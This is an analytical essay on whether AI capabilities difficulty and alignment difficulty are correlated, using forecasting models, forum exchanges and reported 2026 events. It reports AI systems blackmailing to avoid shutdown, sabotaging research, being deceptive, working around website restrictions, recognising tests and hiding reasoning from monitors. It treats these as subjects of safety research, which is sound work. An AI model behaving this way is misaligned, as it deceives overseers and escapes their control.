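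Alignment's difficulty also depends on the system. Keeping a customer-service chatbot polite takes less research than making a superintelligence safe. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (Martin, 2024) describes ten levels of difficulty, based on which techniques would be enough. At level 2, training on human feedback works if developers do it carefully. At levels 4 to 6, they also need tools for inspecting a model's internal activity and AI systems to help with supervision. At level 8, they need a theory of how AI generalizes from its training before they build the system, because experiments on weaker systems no longer help. At level 10, aligning a superintelligence is impossible.

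According to Martin, the level of alignment difficulty depends on the AI's design, the tasks people need it to do, and the amount and complexity of feedback it needs to do them as intended. The design and the tasks also affect how hard the AI is to build, so they could be common causes of both difficulties. If changing the world turns out to require a more capable system than people expected, developers have more to build, and alignment researchers have to control a system that is better at evading their checks.

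Stephen McAleese suggested plotting the difficulty of the tasks separately from the feedback needed. Martin kept a single scale because people's views on the two tend to be correlated. Those who think that only something as hard as self-replicating nanotechnology would make the world safe usually also think that simple feedback will fail, while those who think automated cybersecurity would be enough tend to expect simple feedback to work. But the difficulty of the tasks and the feedback needed may not be correlated in fact.

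### Difficulties that nobody knows to a factor of ten

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described a class of problems whose difficulty people don't know "even to an order of magnitude". His examples include building a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but whose cost people can estimate.

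In his model a problem has a threshold D. People solve it when their total effort reaches D, and not before. He counts its difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range, from X to 10X, has more than about a 30% chance of containing D. Within the plausible range, from x to y, he treats every doubling of effort as equally likely to bring success. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

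$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

For example, if alignment needs somewhere between 100 and 1 million researcher-years, each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5.

With so much uncertainty, even a small shared component matters. In the earlier example, uncertain spending produced a correlation of 0.19 between A and T. A component shared by the two difficulties, uncertain by a factor of only 1.6 in either direction, would raise the correlation to 0.5. If the same component instead made one problem harder and the other easier, the correlation would be −0.12. With the overall spreads unchanged, a 30-year program's chance of finishing before AI arrives, when AI's median arrival is eight years away, would be 5% at a correlation of 0.5 and 14% at −0.12.

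When effort grows each year, the time a project takes does not rise in proportion to its difficulty. Suppose capabilities effort grows 50% a year and AI is due in eight years. If AI turns out to need ten times as much work, it arrives in 13.6 years, not 80. Suppose also that alignment effort grows 20% a year and an alignment program is due to finish in 12 years. If it needs ten times as much work, it takes 24 years. The same increase in difficulty delays AI by less than six years and the program by 12, so even a perfect correlation between the two difficulties would not ensure that the timelines shift equally.

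### Reasons to expect a positive correlation

Alignment and capabilities researchers experiment on the same systems, and they try most ideas on small models first because large ones are expensive. If half the ideas that work on small models also work on large ones, researchers need an average of two large experiments for each useful result, but they need 20 if only one idea in 20 does. Small experiments that are poor guides to large models would therefore slow the search for better training methods and for better ways to detect deception.

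This assumes that capabilities ideas and alignment ideas fail to carry over from small models to large ones for related reasons. They may not. A method that makes training cheaper might work at every size, while a deception detector might stop working once models are clever enough to notice it. Small experiments would then be a good guide for capabilities researchers but a poor one for alignment researchers.

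Insight into how minds work could also serve both fields. Someone who understood how a network forms concepts might use the knowledge to build a better network or to check what an existing one is trying to do. Suppose AI still needs $n_T$ discoveries and alignment $n_A$, that $k$ of these are the same, and that all are equally uncertain and independent of one another. The correlation between the two amounts of work is

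$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{n_A n_T}}$$

If AI needs ten discoveries, alignment needs 20 and they share five, the correlation between the difficulty of the two problems is 0.35. This assumes that the discoveries are equally hard, which they seldom are. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single sub-question may account for almost all of a problem's difficulty. The correlation could be close to 1 if the two fields share that sub-question, but close to zero if they share only easy ones, however many they share.

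### The exchange of September 2025

Forecasters discussed the thesis in the comments on *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), a forum essay defending *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about superintelligence by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that people will probably have enormous amounts of AI labor to use on safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. His example was a million AIs, somewhat smarter than humans, each working on the problem for 100 years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work out of AIs without substantially slowing AI development first.

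Greenblatt answered with a rough model in which a company spends 5% of its resources on preventing an AI takeover and the rest on making AI more capable. At some point its AIs are good enough to do all its safety work. If those AIs are aligned, their task is to keep each stronger generation aligned. He guessed that they would succeed if more than 100,000 of them could do the equivalent of 20 years' work before AI became far more capable again.

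At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes six months. Greenblatt thought there was about a 65% chance that the jump in capability would come sooner. However, the AIs would improve as they worked, which he estimated would cut the time they needed to less than three weeks. He gave them about an 80% chance of success. He was more worried about the earlier step of aligning the first AIs to take over the work.

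Habryka pointed out that the model needed only a fiftieth of the labor in Greenblatt's original example. Greenblatt replied that the difference was within his margin of error, and that he had mostly picked numbers to see how things worked out. An estimate that could be off by a factor of 50 fits Cotton-Barratt's description of an unknown difficulty.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then raised the shared-difficulty thesis, arguing that if extra work on capabilities brings rapidly diminishing returns, extra work on safety probably does too. Greenblatt restated the idea in terms of takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff implies that research labor produces little progress in capabilities, and it probably produces little in alignment either, because of common causes such as small experiments and theory that don't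 generalize well. Greenblatt mostly agreed and said his analysis had left this out.

He didn't see why the correlation should make his probabilities more extreme, as Lifland had claimed. Lifland explained that a slow takeoff is good for safety and hard alignment is bad, so if they tend to occur together, they offset each other and fewer worlds are very good or very bad.

The lognormal model used earlier for A and T supports Lifland, since a positive correlation moves the odds it gives away from one half. But Greenblatt treats the 20 years of labor as a known requirement in his 80% estimate. If the requirement is as uncertain as the time available, his chance of success falls to 72%. Adding a correlation of 0.5 brings it back to 80%, so here the correlation only offsets the effect of the uncertainty that Lifland wanted to add first.

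### Takeoff speed is not arrival time

The commenters under Raemon's essay were discussing how fast AI improves once it can do research, rather than when it will be able to. Fast progress might bring human-level AI soon and then stall, perhaps for years, until someone finds a new approach. Or rising costs might make progress very slow until AI learns to improve itself, and then progress might become very fast. The exchange therefore supports a link between slow takeoff and hard alignment, but it supports one between late AI and hard alignment only if the same diminishing returns are already slowing research today.

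One AI forecaster has warned that the term "slow takeoff" makes it easy to assume, without argument, that a slow takeoff would also bring public awareness of the danger or make alignment much easier. A common definition calls takeoff slow if the world's economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The forecaster considers this arbitrary and would rather discuss the dates of particular milestones, such as the automation of coding, and the gaps between them. A critic replied that whether progress will be smooth or sudden has been a central disagreement in AI safety for about a decade, and that arguing over dates would replace it with shallower forecasting.

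The word "hard" can bring in unstated assumptions, because people use it to support opposite conclusions. Lifland associates slow takeoff with hard alignment. Many people who expect gradual progress associate it with easy alignment, because researchers can test their methods on each new system before the next one appears. Both may be right if they mean different things by "hard". Diminishing returns make each advance take more labor, even as gradual progress gives researchers more chances to catch mistakes.

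### A simple core of intelligence

Greenblatt gave Lifland one reason to expect a negative correlation between the difficulty of AI and the difficulty of alignment. Intelligence may have a small, simple core that people can find largely from first principles. In that case AI needs little research, because a few people with the right idea could replace years of expensive engineering. Alignment becomes harder, because a system that suddenly acquires the core may be so unlike its predecessors that methods tested on them fail. Level 8 of Martin's scale describes this situation.

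The argument is stronger for the speed of takeoff than for the date of AI's arrival. A simple idea can take a very long time to find, as wheeled suitcases did. If the core is simple but obscure, AI may arrive late and then advance abruptly. Alignment would then be hard in a world where AI was also slow to arrive, so the dates of the two would be positively correlated. For a negative correlation, the core has to be both simple and found soon. Cheaper computing power makes that more likely because many groups could afford to search. In 2025, one participant in a forum discussion of the idea estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later.

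The ideas needed for alignment may be simple too. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If so, almost all of the difficulty lies in finding the ideas. If the core of intelligence and the key to alignment are separate ideas, luck in finding one is nearly uncorrelated with luck in finding the other. If understanding the core reveals how an AI comes to have goals, whoever finds it has also done much of the alignment work.

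### Failures that hide

Capabilities researchers can usually measure their success, but alignment researchers also have to find failures that a model may be trying to hide. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* attributes much of the difficulty of handing safety work to AIs to this problem, which researchers call scheming. Martin expects the resources needed to check whether a system is aligned to grow exponentially as alignment gets harder. In the easiest cases, high scores on honesty tests are enough. In the hardest, even long, realistic simulations and inspection of the model's internals may give false reassurance.

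A difficulty that only one field faces weakens the correlation but doesn't reverse it. If half the variance in $\ln D_A$ comes from hidden failures that are unrelated to how hard AI is to build, the correlation between the two difficulties can't exceed about 0.7, even if they share everything else.

Commenters on Raemon's essay disagreed about how much the fields differ in this way. Greenblatt gave an illustration in which safety research done by AIs goes badly wrong in 10% of worlds while capabilities research continues, and the reverse happens in another 10%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought 20% was very high for exactly one of the two going wrong. He expected them to succeed or fail together unless someone could point to an important structural difference. If each failed independently about 11% of the time, exactly one would fail in 20% of worlds, so Greenblatt's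 illustration left little room for a shared cause.

Greenblatt suggested scheming as a structural difference between the two fields. Shah accepted this for research that directly studies what makes models scheme. But he thought such research could probably avoid very long tasks, while capabilities researchers will have to deal with them, so each field may have its own difficulty. He also argued that AI-run capabilities research will need good judgment on questions whose answers are hard to check. If he is right, the contrast between measurable capabilities and unmeasurable alignment will fade as AI advances, and the two fields' difficulties will become more alike.

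### Late AI may have a new design

The longer AI takes to develop, the more likely it is that researchers will have replaced today's designs. Martin notes that a decade ago the most promising route seemed to be agents that learn by trial and error, combined with search, rather than language models. Alignment methods that depend on a particular design can lose much of their value when the design changes.

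Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher, expects a future kind of AI built on the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, which could lose an advantage that today's language models have. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that these models are fairly easy to make helpful because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. When people write kindly, they are usually not hiding a plan to betray someone, so a model that imitates them mostly isn't either. Later training selects among the habits learned by imitation. In a made-up example, imitation raises a model's chance of outputting a correct proof of a difficult theorem from one in $10^{50}$ to 0.1%, a factor of $10^{47}$, and all later training raises it to 30%, a factor of 300.

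A brain-like AI would learn what people do without wanting to do the same. Byrnes compares it to a person without social instincts who sees someone waiting in line for ice cream and learns where to get it, but feels no urge to wait politely. The AI's goals would depend on its reward function, the code that scores its experiences as good or bad. Nobody knows how to write one that makes kindness rewarding in itself. Byrnes concludes that, without new ideas, the AI would only pretend to be kind, though he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about solving the problem.

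This argument undermines the idea that both fields learn from the same systems, since alignment researchers would learn little about a brain-like AI from working with language models. But it strengthens the correlation between when AI arrives and when alignment research finishes, because a change of design delays both. Suppose a 12-year alignment program studies today's models, which would become transformative AI in eight years if their design were good enough. It isn't, so researchers adopt a new design in year 6 and AI arrives in year 16. If the change makes half of the program's first six years of work useless, the program finishes in year 15. If it makes all of that work useless, the program finishes in year 18, two years after AI arrives.

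A program that doesn't depend on any design loses nothing and finishes in year 12, with four years to spare. A new design could also be easier to align than the old one. One of Byrnes's readers objected that brain-like AI is only one of many possible successors, some of them safer. The reader added that if an AI resembled a brain closely enough, people might be able to make it kind through whatever makes some humans kind.

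*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years ("early AI") with work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("late AI"). People have a better idea of what will be useful if AI comes soon, which Cotton-Barratt calls "nearsightedness". Researchers at his institute gave five estimates of how relevant current work is to early AI compared with late AI, ranging from 0.5 to 3 times as relevant, with a median of 1.5. They also expected late AI to receive far more safety work in total, with a median estimate of ten times as much. On those numbers, the extra work would easily make up for the lower relevance.

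The same researchers thought AI was much less likely in the first 20 years than in the following 50, with a median ratio of about one to five. The first period ends in 2035, and the current Metaculus median of 2030 falls inside it. If AI arrives by then, there may be no time for the additional safety work.

### Four imagined worlds

Whether alignment is harder when AI is harder depends on why AI is hard. For each of four worlds, the table gives the likely sign of the correlation between the two difficulties as the details of that world vary. The last two columns are invented medians for when AI arrives and when an alignment program finishes.

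| World | Likely sign | Premise | AI | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | Positive | If scaling falls short, companies use training that makes models harder to align | 4 years | 8 years |
| One insight is missing | Negative | A simpler insight is easier to find and causes a more sudden jump | 10 years | 25 years |
| Many insights are missing | Positive | Both fields need many of the same discoveries | 25 years | 30 years |
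| AI copies the brain | Weakly positive | Research on how the brain learns also explains what it wants | 30 years | 12 years |

If scaling up today's models is enough to reach transformative AI, developers might get most of the way by imitating human text, or they might need much more reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning makes models more competent but also makes hidden scheming more common, because it rewards success by whatever means. If he is right, AI takes longer and is harder to align in the worlds where imitation falls short. This correlation would disappear if companies learned to reward success without also rewarding cheating, which Byrnes does not rule out.

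If one insight is missing, progress in AI could stall and then jump. The simple-core argument is strongest here, since a simpler insight would be found sooner and leave less time to test anything at intermediate levels of capability. The sign is negative only if the insight explains how to make an AI capable but not how it forms goals. If it explained both, the sign would be positive.

If AI still requires many insights, no single discovery is likely to change everything at once, and researchers in both capabilities and alignment can build on each advance. If more is left to discover about intelligence, more is probably left to discover about aligning it. Repeated design changes would also force some alignment work to start over, which adds to the positive correlation between the difficulty of AI and the difficulty of alignment for research programs tied to particular systems. The correlation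 would be near zero for a program whose questions have little to do with how AI works, such as what makes an institution legitimate.

If AI copies the brain, neuroscience becomes part of both alignment and capabilities research. Byrnes locates human learning mainly in the cortex, and the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Capabilities researchers need to understand how the cortex learns, while Byrnes hopes to use the reward function to give an AI something like human social instincts. According to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he has studied neuroscience for five years with alignment in mind. Better tools for mapping brains would speed up both efforts. But someone could work out how the cortex learns before anyone understands human drives. AI would then arrive early while alignment was still far off, so the positive correlation between progress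 in the two fields is weak.

Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, which would rule out the first world. The models' recent success at proving theorems is evidence against an early plateau, but it doesn't show that they can become that dangerous without a new idea.

The correlation across all four worlds can differ from the correlation within each. If the four are equally likely, the logarithms of the invented medians have a correlation of 0.5, mainly because AI and alignment both come early in the scaling world. Without that world, the correlation is about −0.5. The result is just as sensitive to the brain-copying world. If neuroscience doesn't explain human drives and the program there takes 40 years instead of 12, the correlation is about 0.9 with or without the scaling world. Two forecasters who agree about every link between the fields could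 therefore disagree about the correlation's sign because they assign different probabilities to the worlds.

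## What events since 2022 show about the link

Since 2022, AI has improved enormously and alignment research has grown as well. This doesn't settle forecasters' disagreement about the correlation, because there is only one history to learn from, and almost everything connected with AI has grown in it.

### Why growing together proves little

Suppose that each year the number of safety researchers grows 21% and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, as in the earlier estimates, but the two are unconnected. Each fluctuates randomly around its trend, typically by about 10% for researchers and 30% for chips. Over five yearly readings, the logarithms of the two series would still have a correlation of about 0.9, only because both are growing.

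The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, and ask whether safety groups hired faster than usual in the years when chip sales grew faster than usual. But five yearly figures give only four changes, and with four pairs of numbers, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

A shock to only one field is more informative because a forecaster can check whether the other field reacts. Safety research has had two such shocks since 2022. It lost a major funder when FTX collapsed, and OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team.

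### The collapse of FTX

The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had promised much of their wealth to charity. Their Future Fund, which had AI safety among its main causes, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. FTX went bankrupt on November 11 after misusing its customers' money, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

If a fifth of the $160 million was for AI safety, the field lost at least $32 million a year in funding. Some charities also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay the bankrupt FTX about $27 million, the full amount it had received from the company in 2022.

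But investors kept funding capabilities. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Funding for safety and capabilities could therefore move in opposite directions, at least for a few months, when the funders owned different assets. Forecasters can infer little from this about the coming years, when wealth from AI shares may fund much more of the safety field.

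Safety funding soon recovered. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024, about five times the assumed loss. Alarm at ChatGPT and its successors may have contributed, but so may rising share prices. Shares in Meta, the source of most of Coefficient Giving's money, roughly quadrupled between early November 2022 and the end of 2023. Because both happened at once, we can't tell how much of the recovery was a direct response to AI progress and how much came from changes in donors' wealth.

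A short gap in funding also delays a long program only slightly. With an elasticity of 0.2, a program that lost a third of its money for one year would do research 8% more slowly that year and finish about four weeks late. A team that broke up would lose far more time. McAleese's count can't show how many teams broke up, because it uses current staff numbers for past years.

The shock wasn't entirely one-sided, since FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The bankrupt company sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. If FTX's founders had held on to the shares and donated as they had promised, safety funding would have depended on the value of AI companies years before Anthropic's employees had stock to give away.

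### The loss of OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI gave its superalignment team four years to finish its work. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. He especially wanted to hire machine learning researchers and engineers who had done little alignment work, which would have brought new people into the field.

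OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into the team's four-year plan. The team's roughly 25 members made up about 5% of the world's technical safety researchers, if McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025 are right and the field grew steadily between them. OpenAI kept expanding afterward, and by March 2026 it had almost six times as many staff as in late 2023.

OpenAI could evidently make rapid progress for two years without this team. That isn't surprising, since the team worked on future systems while other employees trained the company's products to follow instructions. Losing those employees would have been a much stronger test of whether capabilities research depends on alignment research.

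The field lost less than OpenAI did. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a former member of the team, also works on alignment there. The boom had created a rival with the money and chips to employ them. Losing one team can therefore delay that team's program by years but alignment research as a whole by a few months.

In both cases, capabilities research continued despite a shock to safety research. This is evidence that capabilities research needs little from independent safety groups or long-term alignment teams in the short run. There has been no slump in AI since 2022, so events in this period can't show how alignment research would respond to one, which a funder would need to know to estimate the correlation.

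### Has AI become easier to build?

Under the shared-difficulty thesis, if AI turns out to need less research than people expected, alignment should tend to need less too, regardless of budgets.

The most striking recent evidence on AI comes from OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity fell by 2% a year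 before the change and 14% a year after it.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of forum posts, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model the company finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the gains since February are spread over the period since early 2024, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the old rate. gw argues that other explanations should have to improve on this one, but doesn't claim it is certain.

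The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small, and that the way its models divide text into units has changed. He reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but doubts that it is.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Progress on broader capability indices did not speed up in early 2026 as progress on loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they produce while working on a problem, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring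 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Those broader indices had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures, based on unusual machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes that the blogger still adds to, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the rate of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

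AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. It is less clear how much of this is due to low difficulty, because companies have also put in far more effort. OpenAI, for example, had many times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. In the notation used earlier, $T$ can shrink because $D_T$ was smaller than people thought or because $S_T$ was larger, and only a small $D_T$ would support a forecast that alignment is easy too.

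### Teaching a model why

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behavior and carry over to situations unlike the tests.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so their pretraining data could not have included them. Sonnet 4's score was its average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios designed to tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

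| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar traps | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

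A token is a word or part of a word. Training on the advice was the most efficient, although the advice resembled the test least. A person asks for help with a dilemma, and the model only has to answer. A model trained on the advice also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19%.

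In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which might have erased them.

The study also traced the original failure to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That had been enough for a chatbot, but it didn't carry over once the model could use tools and act by itself. Progress in capabilities had therefore created a new alignment problem. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, and by November it had Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on these tests.

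A perfect score can mislead, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored almost perfectly, but Anthropic had trained it directly on traps like those in the tests, and it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on interpretability research, attributes Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests to the model recognizing when it was being tested.

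Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods will work as models become more capable, and that aligning superintelligence is still unsolved. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

Another experiment gives some evidence about larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. By a common rule, a model's size should grow with the square root of the computing power used to train it, so a 4.7-fold increase corresponds to about two years of growth at the recent rate. But each attempt allowed only about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, so the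 models were far smaller than commercial ones. Researchers also already knew how to measure the ten failures.

### Trouble with the newest models

Later in 2026, the companies' most advanced models gave less encouraging results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

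Claude also overstepped limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which it worked around restrictions on real websites, for example to get data that required a fee, or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behavior much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

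Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thinks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). This is a more pessimistic judgment than the one in *Teaching Claude Why*. The two are compatible, though, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training generalized badly, and reported a few kinds that didn't.

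Lindsey also warns that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning will miss more. Partly for this reason, his team has shifted from a long-term effort to fully understand neural networks to work that could help within 18 months. Rapid capabilities progress can therefore speed up alignment research on current models while drawing people away from programs meant for later ones.

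In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned Claude models was low as of July 2026. But its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, not that alignment training or safeguards had worked. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

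These events are also weak evidence against Byrnes's argument that models are easier to align if they get their abilities by imitating people rather than by reinforcement learning. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's data, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, but pretraining has contributed much more since. If pretraining's larger share were the main influence on alignment, OpenAI's 2026 models should have been relatively well behaved. The evidence is weak because it consists of a single shelved model, and companies have been expanding reinforcement learning at the same time.

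The shelved release was a direct effect in the opposite direction from most of those described earlier, because an alignment failure delayed a more capable model. The effect was small, since OpenAI continued its research and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something stronger. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would set limits on pretraining loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. T would then depend on A by design. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so companies could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning.

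### What the next few years could reveal

The alignment results of 2026 can be read as evidence that alignment methods are improving alongside capabilities. Researchers found the cause of a serious failure, fixed it within months, and discovered that explaining reasons to a model works better than drilling it on examples. But these methods may have kept pace only with current models, whose failures people can still recognize.

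evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, combines parts of both readings. Writing under that name, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason for such worry. Even people who are optimistic about monitoring and similar safeguards typically expect them to fail once people can't recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay expects different methods to fail at around the same time.

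The difference matters to a funder. Suppose the median estimate for AI's arrival falls from eight years away to four because AI has proved easier than expected. If the 12-year alignment program has become proportionally easier, its median falls to six years, and at a correlation of 0.5 it keeps its 31% chance of finishing first. If only the work on current models has become easier and the program still needs 12 years, its chance falls to about 8%.

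The two readings make different predictions about the next few years.

| What to watch | Methods are improving alongside capabilities | Methods only keep pace on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Training that fixed the last generation | Works on the next with small changes | Needs replacing after each large gain in ability |
| Behavior when a model can't tell it is being tested | Gets better with each generation | Falls further behind its behavior on obvious tests |
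| Releases held back over alignment | Become rarer | Become more common, if companies keep their standards |
| Why outside reviewers consider the risk low | Evidence about what models are trying to do | Models' limited abilities, until they are no longer limited |
| Failures of different safeguards | Occur separately | Occur together |

A few generations of models could be enough to favor one reading. Suppose that a large gain in ability brings a serious new kind of failure 30% of the time if methods are really improving, and 70% of the time if they only keep pace. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three such gains in a row, each with a new failure, should then put the odds at about 13 to 1 that methods are only keeping pace. The odds should move less if the three failures have the same cause.

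Three gains without a new failure would be weaker evidence for optimism than this arithmetic implies, because a model that recognizes tests and hides its goals would produce the same record. Researchers can't distinguish the pessimist's worst case from the outcome the optimist predicts until the model is capable enough to stop hiding, unless they can build tests it doesn't recognize or read its goals from its internal activity.
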